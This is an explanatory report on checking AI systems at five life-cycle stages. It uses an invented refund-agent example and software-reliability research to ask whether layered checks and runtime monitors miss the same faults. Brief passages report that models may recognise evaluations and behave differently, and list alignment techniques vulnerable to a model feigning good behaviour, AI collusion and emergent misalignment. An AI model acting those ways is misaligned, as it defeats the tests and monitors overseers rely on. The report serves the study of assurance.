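# Checking AI systems at design, build, test, deployment and runtime: what each stage catches and whether layers work

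## The five stages and what each can see

AI assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that an AI system will behave acceptably, and the evidence from that work. The idea is older than AI, since engineers who build aircraft controls or reactors have long had to show why a system deserves trust before anyone depends on it. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard for the field's vocabulary, bases assurance on claims about a system, supported by argument and evidence throughout its life cycle. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) applies the idea to machine learning but uses "assurance" only for the evidence.

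Developers can gather such evidence at five points. A design-time check examines requirements, hazards, architecture or a formal model before the system exists. A build-time check examines the system's code, training data, configuration and compiled files, and the reward signals that favour some answers over others during training. A test-time check runs the finished system on chosen inputs before release. A deploy-time check can block a release or limit how many people get the new version. A runtime check examines live inputs, outputs or actions, and can block one, fall back to something safer or alert a person.

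"Test time" has a second meaning in machine learning, where researchers use it for any time a trained model handles an input, as opposed to training time. "Test-time compute" is the computation a model uses to answer a user, which in the five-stage scheme happens mostly at runtime, after the release tests.

Other sources divide a system's life differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) has only two phases, development and use, and counts every repair or update as development. Ashmore and colleagues use four stages, two of which (data management and model learning) fall under "build" here. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* has design, develop, deploy and operate, while *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) has six stages. This report separates testing from deployment because a system can change between the last test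 and the first customer.

### Faults, failures and the two ways a check goes wrong

A fault is a defect in the system, and a failure is the wrong behaviour it causes when something triggers it. A refund program that divides by the number of items in an order has a fault from the day a programmer writes it, but it fails only when an empty order arrives. Until then, Avižienis and colleagues would call the fault dormant, and many faults stay dormant for years. Khlaaf (2023) warns in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that usage varies between standards. The meaning of "error" varies most. Khlaaf's definitions place it before the fault, often as a human slip, whereas Avižienis and colleagues use it for the bad internal state between fault and failure.

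A check can miss a real problem, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging something acceptable. Its miss rate is the share of problems it lets through, which depends on whether one counts faults or failures, the wrong behaviour that faults cause. If a review finds nine of ten faults, its miss rate by faults is 10%. If the tenth fault causes 80% of the failures, its miss rate by failures is 80%.

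### A refund agent on paper and in parts

In an invented example, a shop lets an AI agent grant refunds. The agent is a language model that reads a customer's message, looks up the order and can call a payment tool that sends money back. The shop has a written refund policy, has trained the model further on 60,000 old support tickets, and gives it a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The agent handles 20,000 conversations a day. It acts as well as talks, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a minor error early in an agent's chain of steps can cascade into a high-impact action.

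At design time nothing is running yet, so reviewers have only the policy, the list of things the payment tool may do, and perhaps a mathematical model of the intended behaviour. Going through the shop's payment methods one by one, a reviewer notices that the policy has no rule for gift cards. Someone who buys a coat with a gift card and returns it might get the refund on a bank card, which would turn gift cards, including stolen ones, into cash. A knowledgeable person can find this gap in an afternoon and fix it by adding one sentence to the policy.

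Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault, meaning that the service complies with its specification but is still unacceptable. Tests are a poor way to find such faults because test writers usually take the right answers from the specification. Khlaaf similarly criticizes AI developers who treat a system as safe if it works as intended. Safety engineers also ask what harm a system can do while doing exactly what its owners wanted.

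Design-time checks can be much more formal than reading a policy. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) models a robot that patrols four waypoints in a nuclear store. A controller slows the robot when the radiation dose passes one threshold, and halts it to await retrieval when the dose passes another. The paper uses model checking, which examines every execution the model allows, whereas simulation and testing explore only some. The resulting guarantee applies only to the model. No design-time check can establish whether the real sensors and batteries behave as the model assumes, or whether a refund agent will behave as assumed when its language model hasn't been trained yet.

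Build-time reviewers can inspect the system's actual components. In ordinary software, much of the behaviour can be read in the code. If the program refuses refunds after thirty days, a reviewer can find the line that makes it do so. A trained model's behaviour also depends on its data. Ashmore and colleagues describe machine-learning development as assembling data sets and experimenting with them until training yields a model that minimises some measure of error. The training code may not mention refunds at all, and running the same code on different tickets produces a different agent. A reviewer who has approved every line therefore still knows very little about who will get a refund.

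The build-time check therefore has to cover the data and the reward signals. In the shop's case, an export script swapped two status codes, so 3,000 tickets in which staff had refused a refund went into training marked "approved". An auditor who draws 200 tickets at random and rereads the original correspondence should find about ten of the mislabeled ones. This work is tedious, and it is less likely to catch rarer faults. If the script had mislabeled only 30 tickets, a sample of 200 would miss all of them about nine times in ten.

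Even a flawless audit of the training data can't show what the model will do with a message it has never seen. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) concludes that training makes unsafe actions less likely but cannot guarantee against them, and recommends "symbolic" guardrails, which are rules that software around the model enforces by deduction. If the payment tool itself blocks refunds larger than what the customer paid, that behaviour is back in code, where a build-time reviewer can read it. The model's other behaviour is harder to check, especially for a shop that buys its underlying model from a developer and cannot inspect most of the training data.

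### The finished agent under test

Once the model, prompt and tools run together, a tester can try requests and see what the agent does. The shop learns this way that its agent gives in to emotional pleas. When told that the coat was for a funeral and that the rent is due, the agent refunds an order four months past the deadline. The fault isn't in any line of code, and probably not in any single ticket. One plausible cause is training on human approval, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, says works well but can make a model sycophantic if there is too much of it.

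This testing includes offline evaluation, which scores the agent on a fixed set of prompts, and red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries and adapt as they go. Both take computing time and expert labour, and somebody has to decide the right answer for every prompt, which Avižienis and colleagues call the oracle problem. Nobody can test every input. If the agent goes wrong in a fraction *p* of conversations, then *n* randomly drawn test conversations will all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, 2,000 tests miss it about 13% of the time. For one that occurs once in 20,000, which at this shop means once a day, they miss it about 90% of the time. Red-teaming is useful because a tester who guesses where the failures are can do far better than random sampling.

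Adding more test prompts does not cover a situation that no tester thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that test conditions always differ somewhat from real use, and that models are increasingly likely to recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it. The shop also cannot rely on the scores that the model's developer publishes, because a strong benchmark result for one model does not establish that the whole system around it behaves correctly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues this point for vehicles and robots.

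### Release and live use

Deployment can change a tested system without anyone noticing. The shop's testers approved an agent whose system prompt forbids refunds above $200 without a person's approval, but the live server still loads an older prompt that lacks this rule. Avižienis and colleagues class wrong settings of this sort as configuration faults and note that they can arise while a new version goes onto a running server. The tests could not have revealed the fault because they ran with the right prompt. A script can catch it at deployment by computing a short fingerprint of the prompt, the model version and the tool permissions in both the tested and live systems, and stopping the release if the fingerprints differ. This check takes very little effort, but it cannot catch any fault that both versions share.

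Other deploy-time mechanisms limit the damage while the operator gathers evidence. In a staged rollout, or canary, a small share of users gets the new version first, and the operator increases the share only if measurements stay good. An A/B test assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares the outcomes, so that a seasonal rise in refunds, such as the one after Christmas, is not mistaken for an effect of the new version. Rollback returns everyone to the previous version but does not recover money already paid out.

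What a deployment test catches depends largely on what the operator measures. In an A/B test scored on customer satisfaction, the agent that gives in to pleas would win. Small canaries are also slow to reveal rare failures. At 1% of traffic, the shop's canary handles 200 conversations a day, so a failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 conversations has only a 63% chance of appearing in the first five days. Waiting longer delays the release, and the customers in the canary bear the risk for everyone else.

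Some evidence exists only after release. A few months in, a group of buyers starts trading the tracking numbers of parcels that went missing and attaching them to orders that arrived safely. Each conversation looks fine on its own, but the same number appears under forty accounts. Nobody could have examined this pattern before release because the traffic didn't exist yet. A runtime monitor that counts repeated numbers can hold the payment and alert a person. Qi and colleagues list other runtime controls, such as permission gates in front of an agent's tools.

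Runtime checks use computing power on every conversation for as long as the system runs, and their false alarms affect real customers. Suppose 20 of a day's 20,000 conversations are fraudulent, and a monitor misses 10% of the frauds and raises a false alarm in 1% of honest conversations. It catches 18 frauds and flags about 200 honest customers, so about eleven in twelve alarms are false. A runtime check also has to decide quickly, often from one conversation, and it can react to a fault only once the fault is in service. If it can only alert someone, the failure may be over before anyone reads the alert.

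The table lists the five stages and the fault that first becomes visible at each. Some of these faults stay visible at later stages but take more work to track down. For example, the mislabelled tickets might show up in testing as odd refunds that take a week to trace.

| Stage | What people examine | What they know only now | Main cost | What stays out of reach | Fault in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
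| Design | Policy, hazards, architecture, formal model | The intended behaviour and its gaps | Expert time | Anything the real parts do differently from the plan | No rule for gift cards |
| Build | Code, training data, reward signals, configuration | The actual parts and where they came from | Audits of data and code | How a trained model will behave on new messages | Refused tickets marked "approved" |
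| Test | The finished system on chosen inputs | Behaviour of the whole | Computing time, graders, red teams | Rare failures, unimagined inputs, later changes | Gives in to emotional pleas |
| Deployment | The live configuration; a small share of users | Differences between tested and live versions; first real traffic | Delay, risk to early users | Faults in both versions; harm that no measurement tracks | Live system prompt differs from the tested one |
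| Runtime | Live inputs, outputs and actions | What users and attackers really do | Computing power on every conversation, false alarms | Harm that looks like normal use | New fraud with traded tracking numbers |

### How the stages feed one another

Work at one stage supplies material for the others. After the design review finds the gift-card gap, the shop writes a dozen test prompts in which customers return goods bought with gift cards, and reuses them for every later version. The shop also uses test results to set the monitor's threshold. Suppose the monitor gives each conversation a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The shop runs it on 5,000 acceptable test conversations and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. This is the source of the 1% false alarm rate, which holds as long as live customers resemble the ones in the tests. Zheng and colleagues propose an architecture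 that connects the stages in the same way. Testing supplies the runtime layer with known failure modes and calibrated thresholds, and counterexamples found in testing are used to correct the formal models.

Failures found at runtime also feed back into the earlier stages. The tracking-number fraud becomes a set of test cases and probably a new line in the policy. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a scheme for tracking such feedback by linking design assumptions to runtime monitors, though they have so far worked out only the design-time part. When a monitor detects a violated assumption, the scheme reopens the claim that depended on it. An estimate of what new evidence would cost, attached at design time, helps engineers decide what to redo first.

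Avižienis and colleagues recommend that engineers repeat verification after each correction, in case it caused new problems. This is especially important for a trained agent, because retraining it to resist pleas can alter the same weights that handle every other request.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Defence in depth is the engineering practice of arranging several protections in succession. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) is a classic statement of it, written by an advisory group for the International Atomic Energy Agency. It describes five levels: preventing abnormal operation, controlling it and detecting failures, controlling the accidents that the designers planned for, limiting severe ones, and emergency response outside the plant. If one level fails, the next takes over. The group considers the independence of the levels a key element, and it does not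 accept having several levels as a reason to keep running a plant without one of them.

The five stages of checking an AI system only partly match this. The design review ends long before a fraudulent claim arrives, so it can only reduce the number of faults left in the agent. Of the five checks, only the runtime check is there to stop the payment.

The best-known picture of the idea is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares defensive layers to slices of cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Some holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as an engineer loading the wrong prompt. Others come from latent conditions, such as the missing gift-card rule,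 which designers, builders and managers leave behind and which may lie dormant for years. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how the model took shape over ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall, and discusses its critics. For this report, the model's main weakness is that it gives no way to tell how large the holes are or how often they line up.

Writers on AI safety have adopted both the term "defence in depth" and the Swiss cheese model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints a Swiss cheese diagram and concludes that current techniques have flaws but that layering them "can offer much stronger protection against risks". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) prefers defence in depth to what it calls the unitary model, the search for one extremely dependable technique, because no known technique is dependable enough alone.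 Industry seems to agree, since *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) finds that companies have converged on stacks of input moderation, output monitoring, validation of agents' actions and continuous red-teaming. It also finds that these stacks provide mainly empirical assurance and rarely guarantee anything.

The claim that several layers of checks are safer than any single one has a modest form and an ambitious one. In the modest form, adding a check to those already in place lowers the number of harmful failures that get through. In the ambitious form, the reductions multiply, so that a handful of mediocre checks amounts to an excellent one. That would require the layers to miss different things, which is why *Towards Safe World Models* argues that defence in depth is more than duplication and calls for safeguards that rely on partly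 independent observations, models and authority. The shop's gift cards show how layers can fail together. If the shop overlooks the gap in its policy and then derives its training labels, test prompts and monitor's rules from that same policy, every layer will miss the same problem. Even the modest form is open to doubt, since a reviewer who knows that four more checks will follow may not look as hard.

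## What probability theory says about combining checks

The ambitious form of the layering claim, that reductions multiply, rests on a rule of probability. If two checks are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, the share of faults that both miss is the product of their miss rates. A design review and a test suite that each miss 20% of faults would together miss 4%, and five such checks, one for each stage, would miss about one fault in 3,000. Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if each fails exactly when the others do, in which case nine of the ten add nothing.

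To find out where real checks lie, one has to know which faults each check misses as well as how many.

### Difficulty and the covariance formula

The mathematics of combining checks comes from research on a similar problem in software reliability. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software dependable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that the correct versions could outvote a faulty one. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that such versions will generally fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate.

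Their argument turns on difficulty. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a job, and let θ(x) be the share of them that would fail on input x. For flight-control software, θ would be higher for a landing in wind shear than for level flight in calm air. If one program fails, the input was probably a difficult one, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too. When the average failure probability is p, two programs written separately both fail on a random input with probability

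p² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, which seems very unlikely for any real task.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one team and easy for another. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, then carried the mathematics over from programs that fail on inputs to checks that miss faults. Let θA(i) be the probability that check A misses fault i, and θB(i) the same for check B. Averaged over all faults, these give the miss rates pA and pB. If neither check influences the other, both miss fault i with probability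 θA(i) × θB(i), and over all faults

joint miss rate = average of θA(i) × θB(i) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulty functions. It is positive if faults that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the correct probability that both miss a fault only when the covariance is zero.

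The formula can still be too optimistic, because it assumes that the checks do not influence each other. If a tester reads the design review and skips whatever the reviewer approved, the two checks together may miss more than the formula predicts.

### Two good checks and two poor ones

Suppose that 90% of a system's faults are easy and a check misses only 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and it misses 90% of those. Its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 9.9%. Adding a second check with the same strengths and weaknesses lowers the miss rate only to 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 8.1%. If the two checks' misses were independent across all faults, the rate would be 0.98%. The second check helps so little because about nine in ten of the faults that get past the first are hard, and it misses 90% of those too. Ten such checks would still miss 3.5% of all faults, compared with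 about one in eleven billion under independence.

Suppose two checks have opposite blind spots. Half of the faults are in written rules and half are in behaviour that the model learned from data. A policy review misses 1% of the rule faults and 90% of the learned ones, and a red team does the reverse. Each check misses 45.5% of all faults, but together they miss only 0.9%, because each fault has to get past one check that misses 1% of its kind and another that misses 90%. If the checks were independent, together they would miss 20.7%.

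Together, the two poor checks let through about a ninth as many faults as the two good ones. How much checks differ in the faults they miss can matter more than how many checks there are, and sometimes more than how good each one is. A developer who scores checks separately and picks the top two could easily end up with the worse pair.

The modest form of the layering claim is better supported. In this model, an extra check cannot raise the joint miss rate, because it can only remove faults that the other checks missed. This assumes that the people responsible for the other checks remain as careful as before.

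### Combining checks on railway signalling programs

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied their model to data from an earlier experiment, in which computer science students looked for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs. Each program contained eight planted faults, chosen from faults that fieldworkers had found at signalling contractors. The analysis used data from 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested how the programs behaved.

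The two groups had trouble with different faults. One fault in the second program escaped 15% of the code readers but 94% of the testers, and another escaped 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers. From such figures Littlewood and colleagues calculated what share of the faults two checks would leave behind:

| Checks applied | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
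| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if they were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In both programs the mixed pair did best, although code reading was the better technique on its own. For the first program the covariance was slightly positive, so assuming independence would have slightly overstated the pair's performance. For the second it was negative, and the pair did better than independence predicts. These results are fairly encouraging for combining different kinds of checks. But the sample was only sixteen faults, and the figures for pairs are calculated from individual results, since no reader and tester worked on a program together.

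The model also implies that if several techniques are equally effective, both alone and in matching combinations, it is best to spread effort across them as evenly as possible. With five rounds of checking and three techniques, for example, a 2-2-1 split is better than a 3-1-1 split. Repeating a single technique is always less effective than it would be if the rounds were independent, unless all faults are equally hard for that technique to find.

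Mixing checks is not always best, however. The researchers separated the faults that involved a particular kind of track label, which testers found easily, from the rest, and considered a hypothetical program in which half the faults were of the label kind. They estimated that testing this program twice would leave 19.2% of the faults undetected, while testing it once and reading the code once would leave 19.4%, even though the covariance was negative. Testing suited that program so much better than code reading did that replacing one of the two rounds of testing gained nothing.

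These are all percentages of faults. The same formulas apply to failures if each fault is weighted by how often it causes one, but the weighting can change how the techniques rank.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Few measurements of this kind exist for AI systems. Dung and Mai instead reason about which conditions would cause the failure of which alignment techniques, the methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. Three of the seven techniques they consider train a model on judgments of its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the judgments. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model supplies them by applying written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor.

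The other four are more varied. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and a new model learns from the combined result.

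Dung and Mai ask whether each technique is vulnerable to seven conditions:

- developers may be unwilling to bear its cost, including any loss of performance;
- AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly;
- a model may learn early in training to feign good behaviour;
- AI systems may collude;
- narrow training, for example on insecure code, may make a model misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment;
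- judging work may be hardly easier than doing it;
- lessons from alignment training may carry over to new situations in dangerous ways.

In the table, "yes" means that they consider the technique vulnerable.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Feigning | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Bad carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
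| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. Developers can add these three techniques to current training most easily, but a developer who stacks them all may have something close to the pair of good checks with the same blind spot. Debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness, which is that training may generalise dangerously to new situations. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining those two. As in the example of opposite blind spots,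 they also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more dependable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

The analysis contains no measurements, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory and uncertain. They define a technique as vulnerable to a condition if the condition gives it a "non-negligible" chance of failing. One technique marked "yes" could fail 2% of the time and another in the same column 80%, so such entries are not enough to compute a covariance. Some entries are also debatable given what the paper says. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as vulnerable to neither.

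The comparison also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations. All seven techniques aim to make the system itself safe through design, training or changes to its internals, so the table provides little evidence about whether a runtime monitor would catch what training missed. Dung and Mai expect monitoring and evaluations to be promising additional layers because they work differently from these techniques.

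### Rare faults and the limits of testing

If failures are common, a developer can skip the theory and measure how often the whole stack of checks fails. The number of trials needed soon becomes a problem when failures are rare.

A random test of 10,000 cases has a 9.5% chance of revealing a fault that one use in 100,000 triggers, and a second test of the same size raises the chance to 18%. A million live uses have a 99.995% chance of triggering the fault, and the shop's refund agent gets that many in fifty days. Live use therefore exposes faults that random tests of a practical size are likely to miss. But someone still has to recognise the failure, and a customer who receives an undeserved refund is unlikely to report it.

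A test with no failures also supports only a modest claim. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one use in 1,000, a tester needs about 4,600 random cases without a failure (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). For one in 10,000, the tester needs about 46,000. The number of cases is roughly 4.6 divided by the failure rate, because a system that fails at that rate would pass that many cases only 1% of the time. Engineers completed a test of this kind for the software that can shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. The cases must resemble real use, and the tester must be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is often hard with a language model.

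Some industries need much lower failure rates. A common target for catastrophic failures in aircraft is one per billion flight hours, which Rushby explains in *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009). A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If the aircraft has a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and none should occur in the life of the fleet, each has to be rarer than about once in a billion hours.

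Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long it would take to confirm by testing that a system is this reliable, using the example of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. The average wait for a single failure is over a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000. One failure is too few for a reliable verdict. With conventional limits on the risk of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one, the test with 10,000 copies would take 342 years.

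They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Using data from six programs, they estimated that finding the last fault alone that kept a program from meeting the target would take 19 to 66 years of testing. The estimate is for slow programs, which handle one input a minute, tested at a thousand times normal speed.

The other shortcut is to combine several moderately reliable versions and multiply their failure probabilities. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million executions, the system runs once a second, and it fails only when at least two versions fail at once. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in a hundred million hours. Testers can measure each version's failure rate, but they can't confirm independence, because that requires measuring how often two versions fail together, and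 that rate is too small to measure by testing.

Butler and Finelli show how a clean test record could mislead. Suppose a single version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would estimate a system failure rate about 300 times lower than the true one. Experiments can expose dependence when failures are more frequent, as one by Knight and Leveson had already done.

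The shop can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent grants a bad refund in one conversation in 1,000, and the monitor misses one bad refund in 100 on a standard set of examples. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected bad refund in 100,000 conversations. If the true rate is five times higher, because the pleas that fool the agent also fool the monitor, a test of 10,000 conversations will show no joint failure about 61% of the time. At rates like these, the shop can do better by collecting bad refunds that this agent actually granted and running the monitor on those. It needs about 100,000 conversations to gather a hundred of them. This method wouldn't work for failures that happen once in a billion hours, because no one could collect the examples.

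### Joining test results to proof

In one arrangement, probabilities can be multiplied without assuming that the layers fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Their model is Sizewell B, which has a primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler, hard-wired secondary system.

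Channel A is complex and surely contains faults, so it fails on a randomly chosen demand with some probability pA. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, which here means that it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it is in use. Let pB be the probability that B is not perfect. The derivation is short:

1. The system is safe if A succeeds, and it is also safe if B is perfect. It can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
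2. How often an imperfect B would fail along with A is unknown. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it always does.
3. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about B, whatever demand arrives. Once pA and pB are given, it provides no information about whether A will fail this time, so the two probabilities multiply.

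The result is

probability of system failure ≤ pA × pB

The last step does not work with two ordinary channels. Each channel's probability of failure would depend on the same demand, so a hard demand would make both more likely to fail, and the covariance would return.

The bound combines evidence from different stages. Testers can estimate pA statistically, down to about one in 10,000. The case for a small pB comes largely from design and build, where engineers can prove mathematically that a simple program meets its specification. A proof either holds or doesn't, but safety targets are usually probabilities, so Rushby proposes that an assessor express the remaining doubts about the proof as a probability of perfection. For instance, the requirements may be wrong, or the formal specification may contradict itself, in which case engineers could prove anything from it.

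In the shop, the agent is the complex channel, and the simple channel is a few lines of code in the payment tool that block any refund above the purchase price. Suppose the agent attempts such a refund in one conversation in 1,000, and the reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the block is imperfect. The bound is then one excessive refund in 100,000 conversations, averaged over the reviewers' uncertainty. There is a 99% chance that the block works and no excessive refunds get through, and a 1% chance that up to twenty a day do. The shop has to judge whether that risk is acceptable separately from whether it would accept a steady one excessive refund every five days.

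Dependence arises again when an assessor has to choose values for pA and pB, since nobody knows them exactly. If channel A fails in testing in a way that suggests its developers misread the requirements, the assessor has reason to trust B less too. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the requirements, and would put pA at 0.001 and pB at 0.01 if they did, but pA at 0.01 and pB at 0.5 if they didn't. Multiplying the two averages gives about 0.00011, but the correct average of the products is about 0.00051, more than four times higher. The difference is again a covariance, here between the assessor's beliefs about pA and pB.

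Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that some common cause, such as a misunderstood requirement, defeats both channels. The bound becomes approximately C + pA × pB. With C at one in 100,000, pA at one in 1,000 and pB at one in 100, it comes to about two in 100,000. Improving both channels to one in 10,000 would shrink the product to one in 100 million, but the total would only fall to just above one in 100,000 because C is unchanged. The shop's unwritten gift-card rule belongs in C, which further work on the separate layers will not reduce.

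Littlewood and Rushby report an alternative that doesn't require the assessor to describe how the beliefs depend on each other. The assessor multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. Someone who is 95% confident that pA is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is too can be 85% confident that their product is below one in 100 million. This arithmetic is safe however the beliefs are related, but the doubts add up quickly.

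How much dependence to expect is less settled. Littlewood and Rushby argue that it should come only from common causes, and that the difficulty of particular demands gives no reason to link beliefs about the two channels. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, are more cautious because seeing A fail may suggest that the whole problem is hard, which would make a perfect B less likely. They also note that even a very long run without failures can't distinguish a perfect channel from one that fails extremely rarely. They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below some tiny threshold, and add a small term to the bound for the failures this still allows.

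The bound suits a layer that is simple, has one clear job and can block an action by itself, such as the refund cap or the simple monitors in some aircraft. A second language model that judges the agent's replies cannot plausibly be perfect, so for that kind of layer the developer still has to estimate a covariance.

### The cost in false alarms

Every check that can stop a case can also stop a good one. If three checks each raise a false alarm on 5% of acceptable cases, independently of one another, a good case passes all three with probability 0.95³, or about 85.7%, and the other 14.3% of good cases are stopped. In the shop that would be about 2,850 honest conversations a day. Five such checks would stop 22.6%.

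Overlap between checks has the opposite effect on false alarms, reducing the total. If the three checks object to exactly the same good cases, they stop only 5% of them, and if they never object to the same one, they stop 15%. Checks that differ in what they catch may well differ in what they wrongly flag, so a developer who seeks out diverse checks should expect more false alarms. In Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel system, a backup that can shut down a reactor in an emergency can also shut it down needlessly. Their calculation of total risk therefore adds the harm from needless shutdowns to the harm from missed emergencies.

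A developer can reduce false alarms by stopping a case only when at least two of the three checks flag it. If each check independently flags 5% of good cases, this rule stops only 0.7% of them. But if each check independently misses 10% of bad cases, the share of bad cases that gets through rises from 0.1% to 2.8%.

Voting also works badly on hard cases. If each check has a 60% chance of missing a certain kind of fraud, a majority of three will miss it 65% of the time, so the vote is worse than a single check.

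## Experiments on whether different checks miss the same faults

Eckhardt and Lee showed in theory that separately written programs should tend to fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether real programs do. Engineers were already using pairs of separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. Each program in a pair serves as a runtime check on the other, but the check is useless when both make the same mistake.

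### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson had students in advanced computer science classes write 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it first. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other but let them consult textbooks. They answered questions by email to avoid accidentally giving anyone a hint in conversation.

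Each student received fifteen worked examples for debugging. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Each program got a different set of inputs, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. A test this short misses many faults. For example, one programmer typed the wrong array index, which later caused 1,297 failures in a million runs. A program with a fault that rare passes 200 random tests about 77% of the time.

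All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. The researchers compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had been tested on several million cases. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, and the run counted as a failure if any of them was wrong. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed about 700 times, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or just under 1%.

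If the programs fail independently and program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The probability P₁ that exactly one fails follows from the same failure rates, and the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over a million inputs, this gives about 127 expected joint failures, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?*, which revisits the experiment. The actual number was 1,255. Chance alone would typically make the count vary by about 11, and the excess was a hundred times that. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

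In some pairs, one program failed on every input that the other failed on. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have shared none.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but rounding made the programs give wrong answers in borderline cases. Another shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. The points are in line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the 180° case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program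 failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail.

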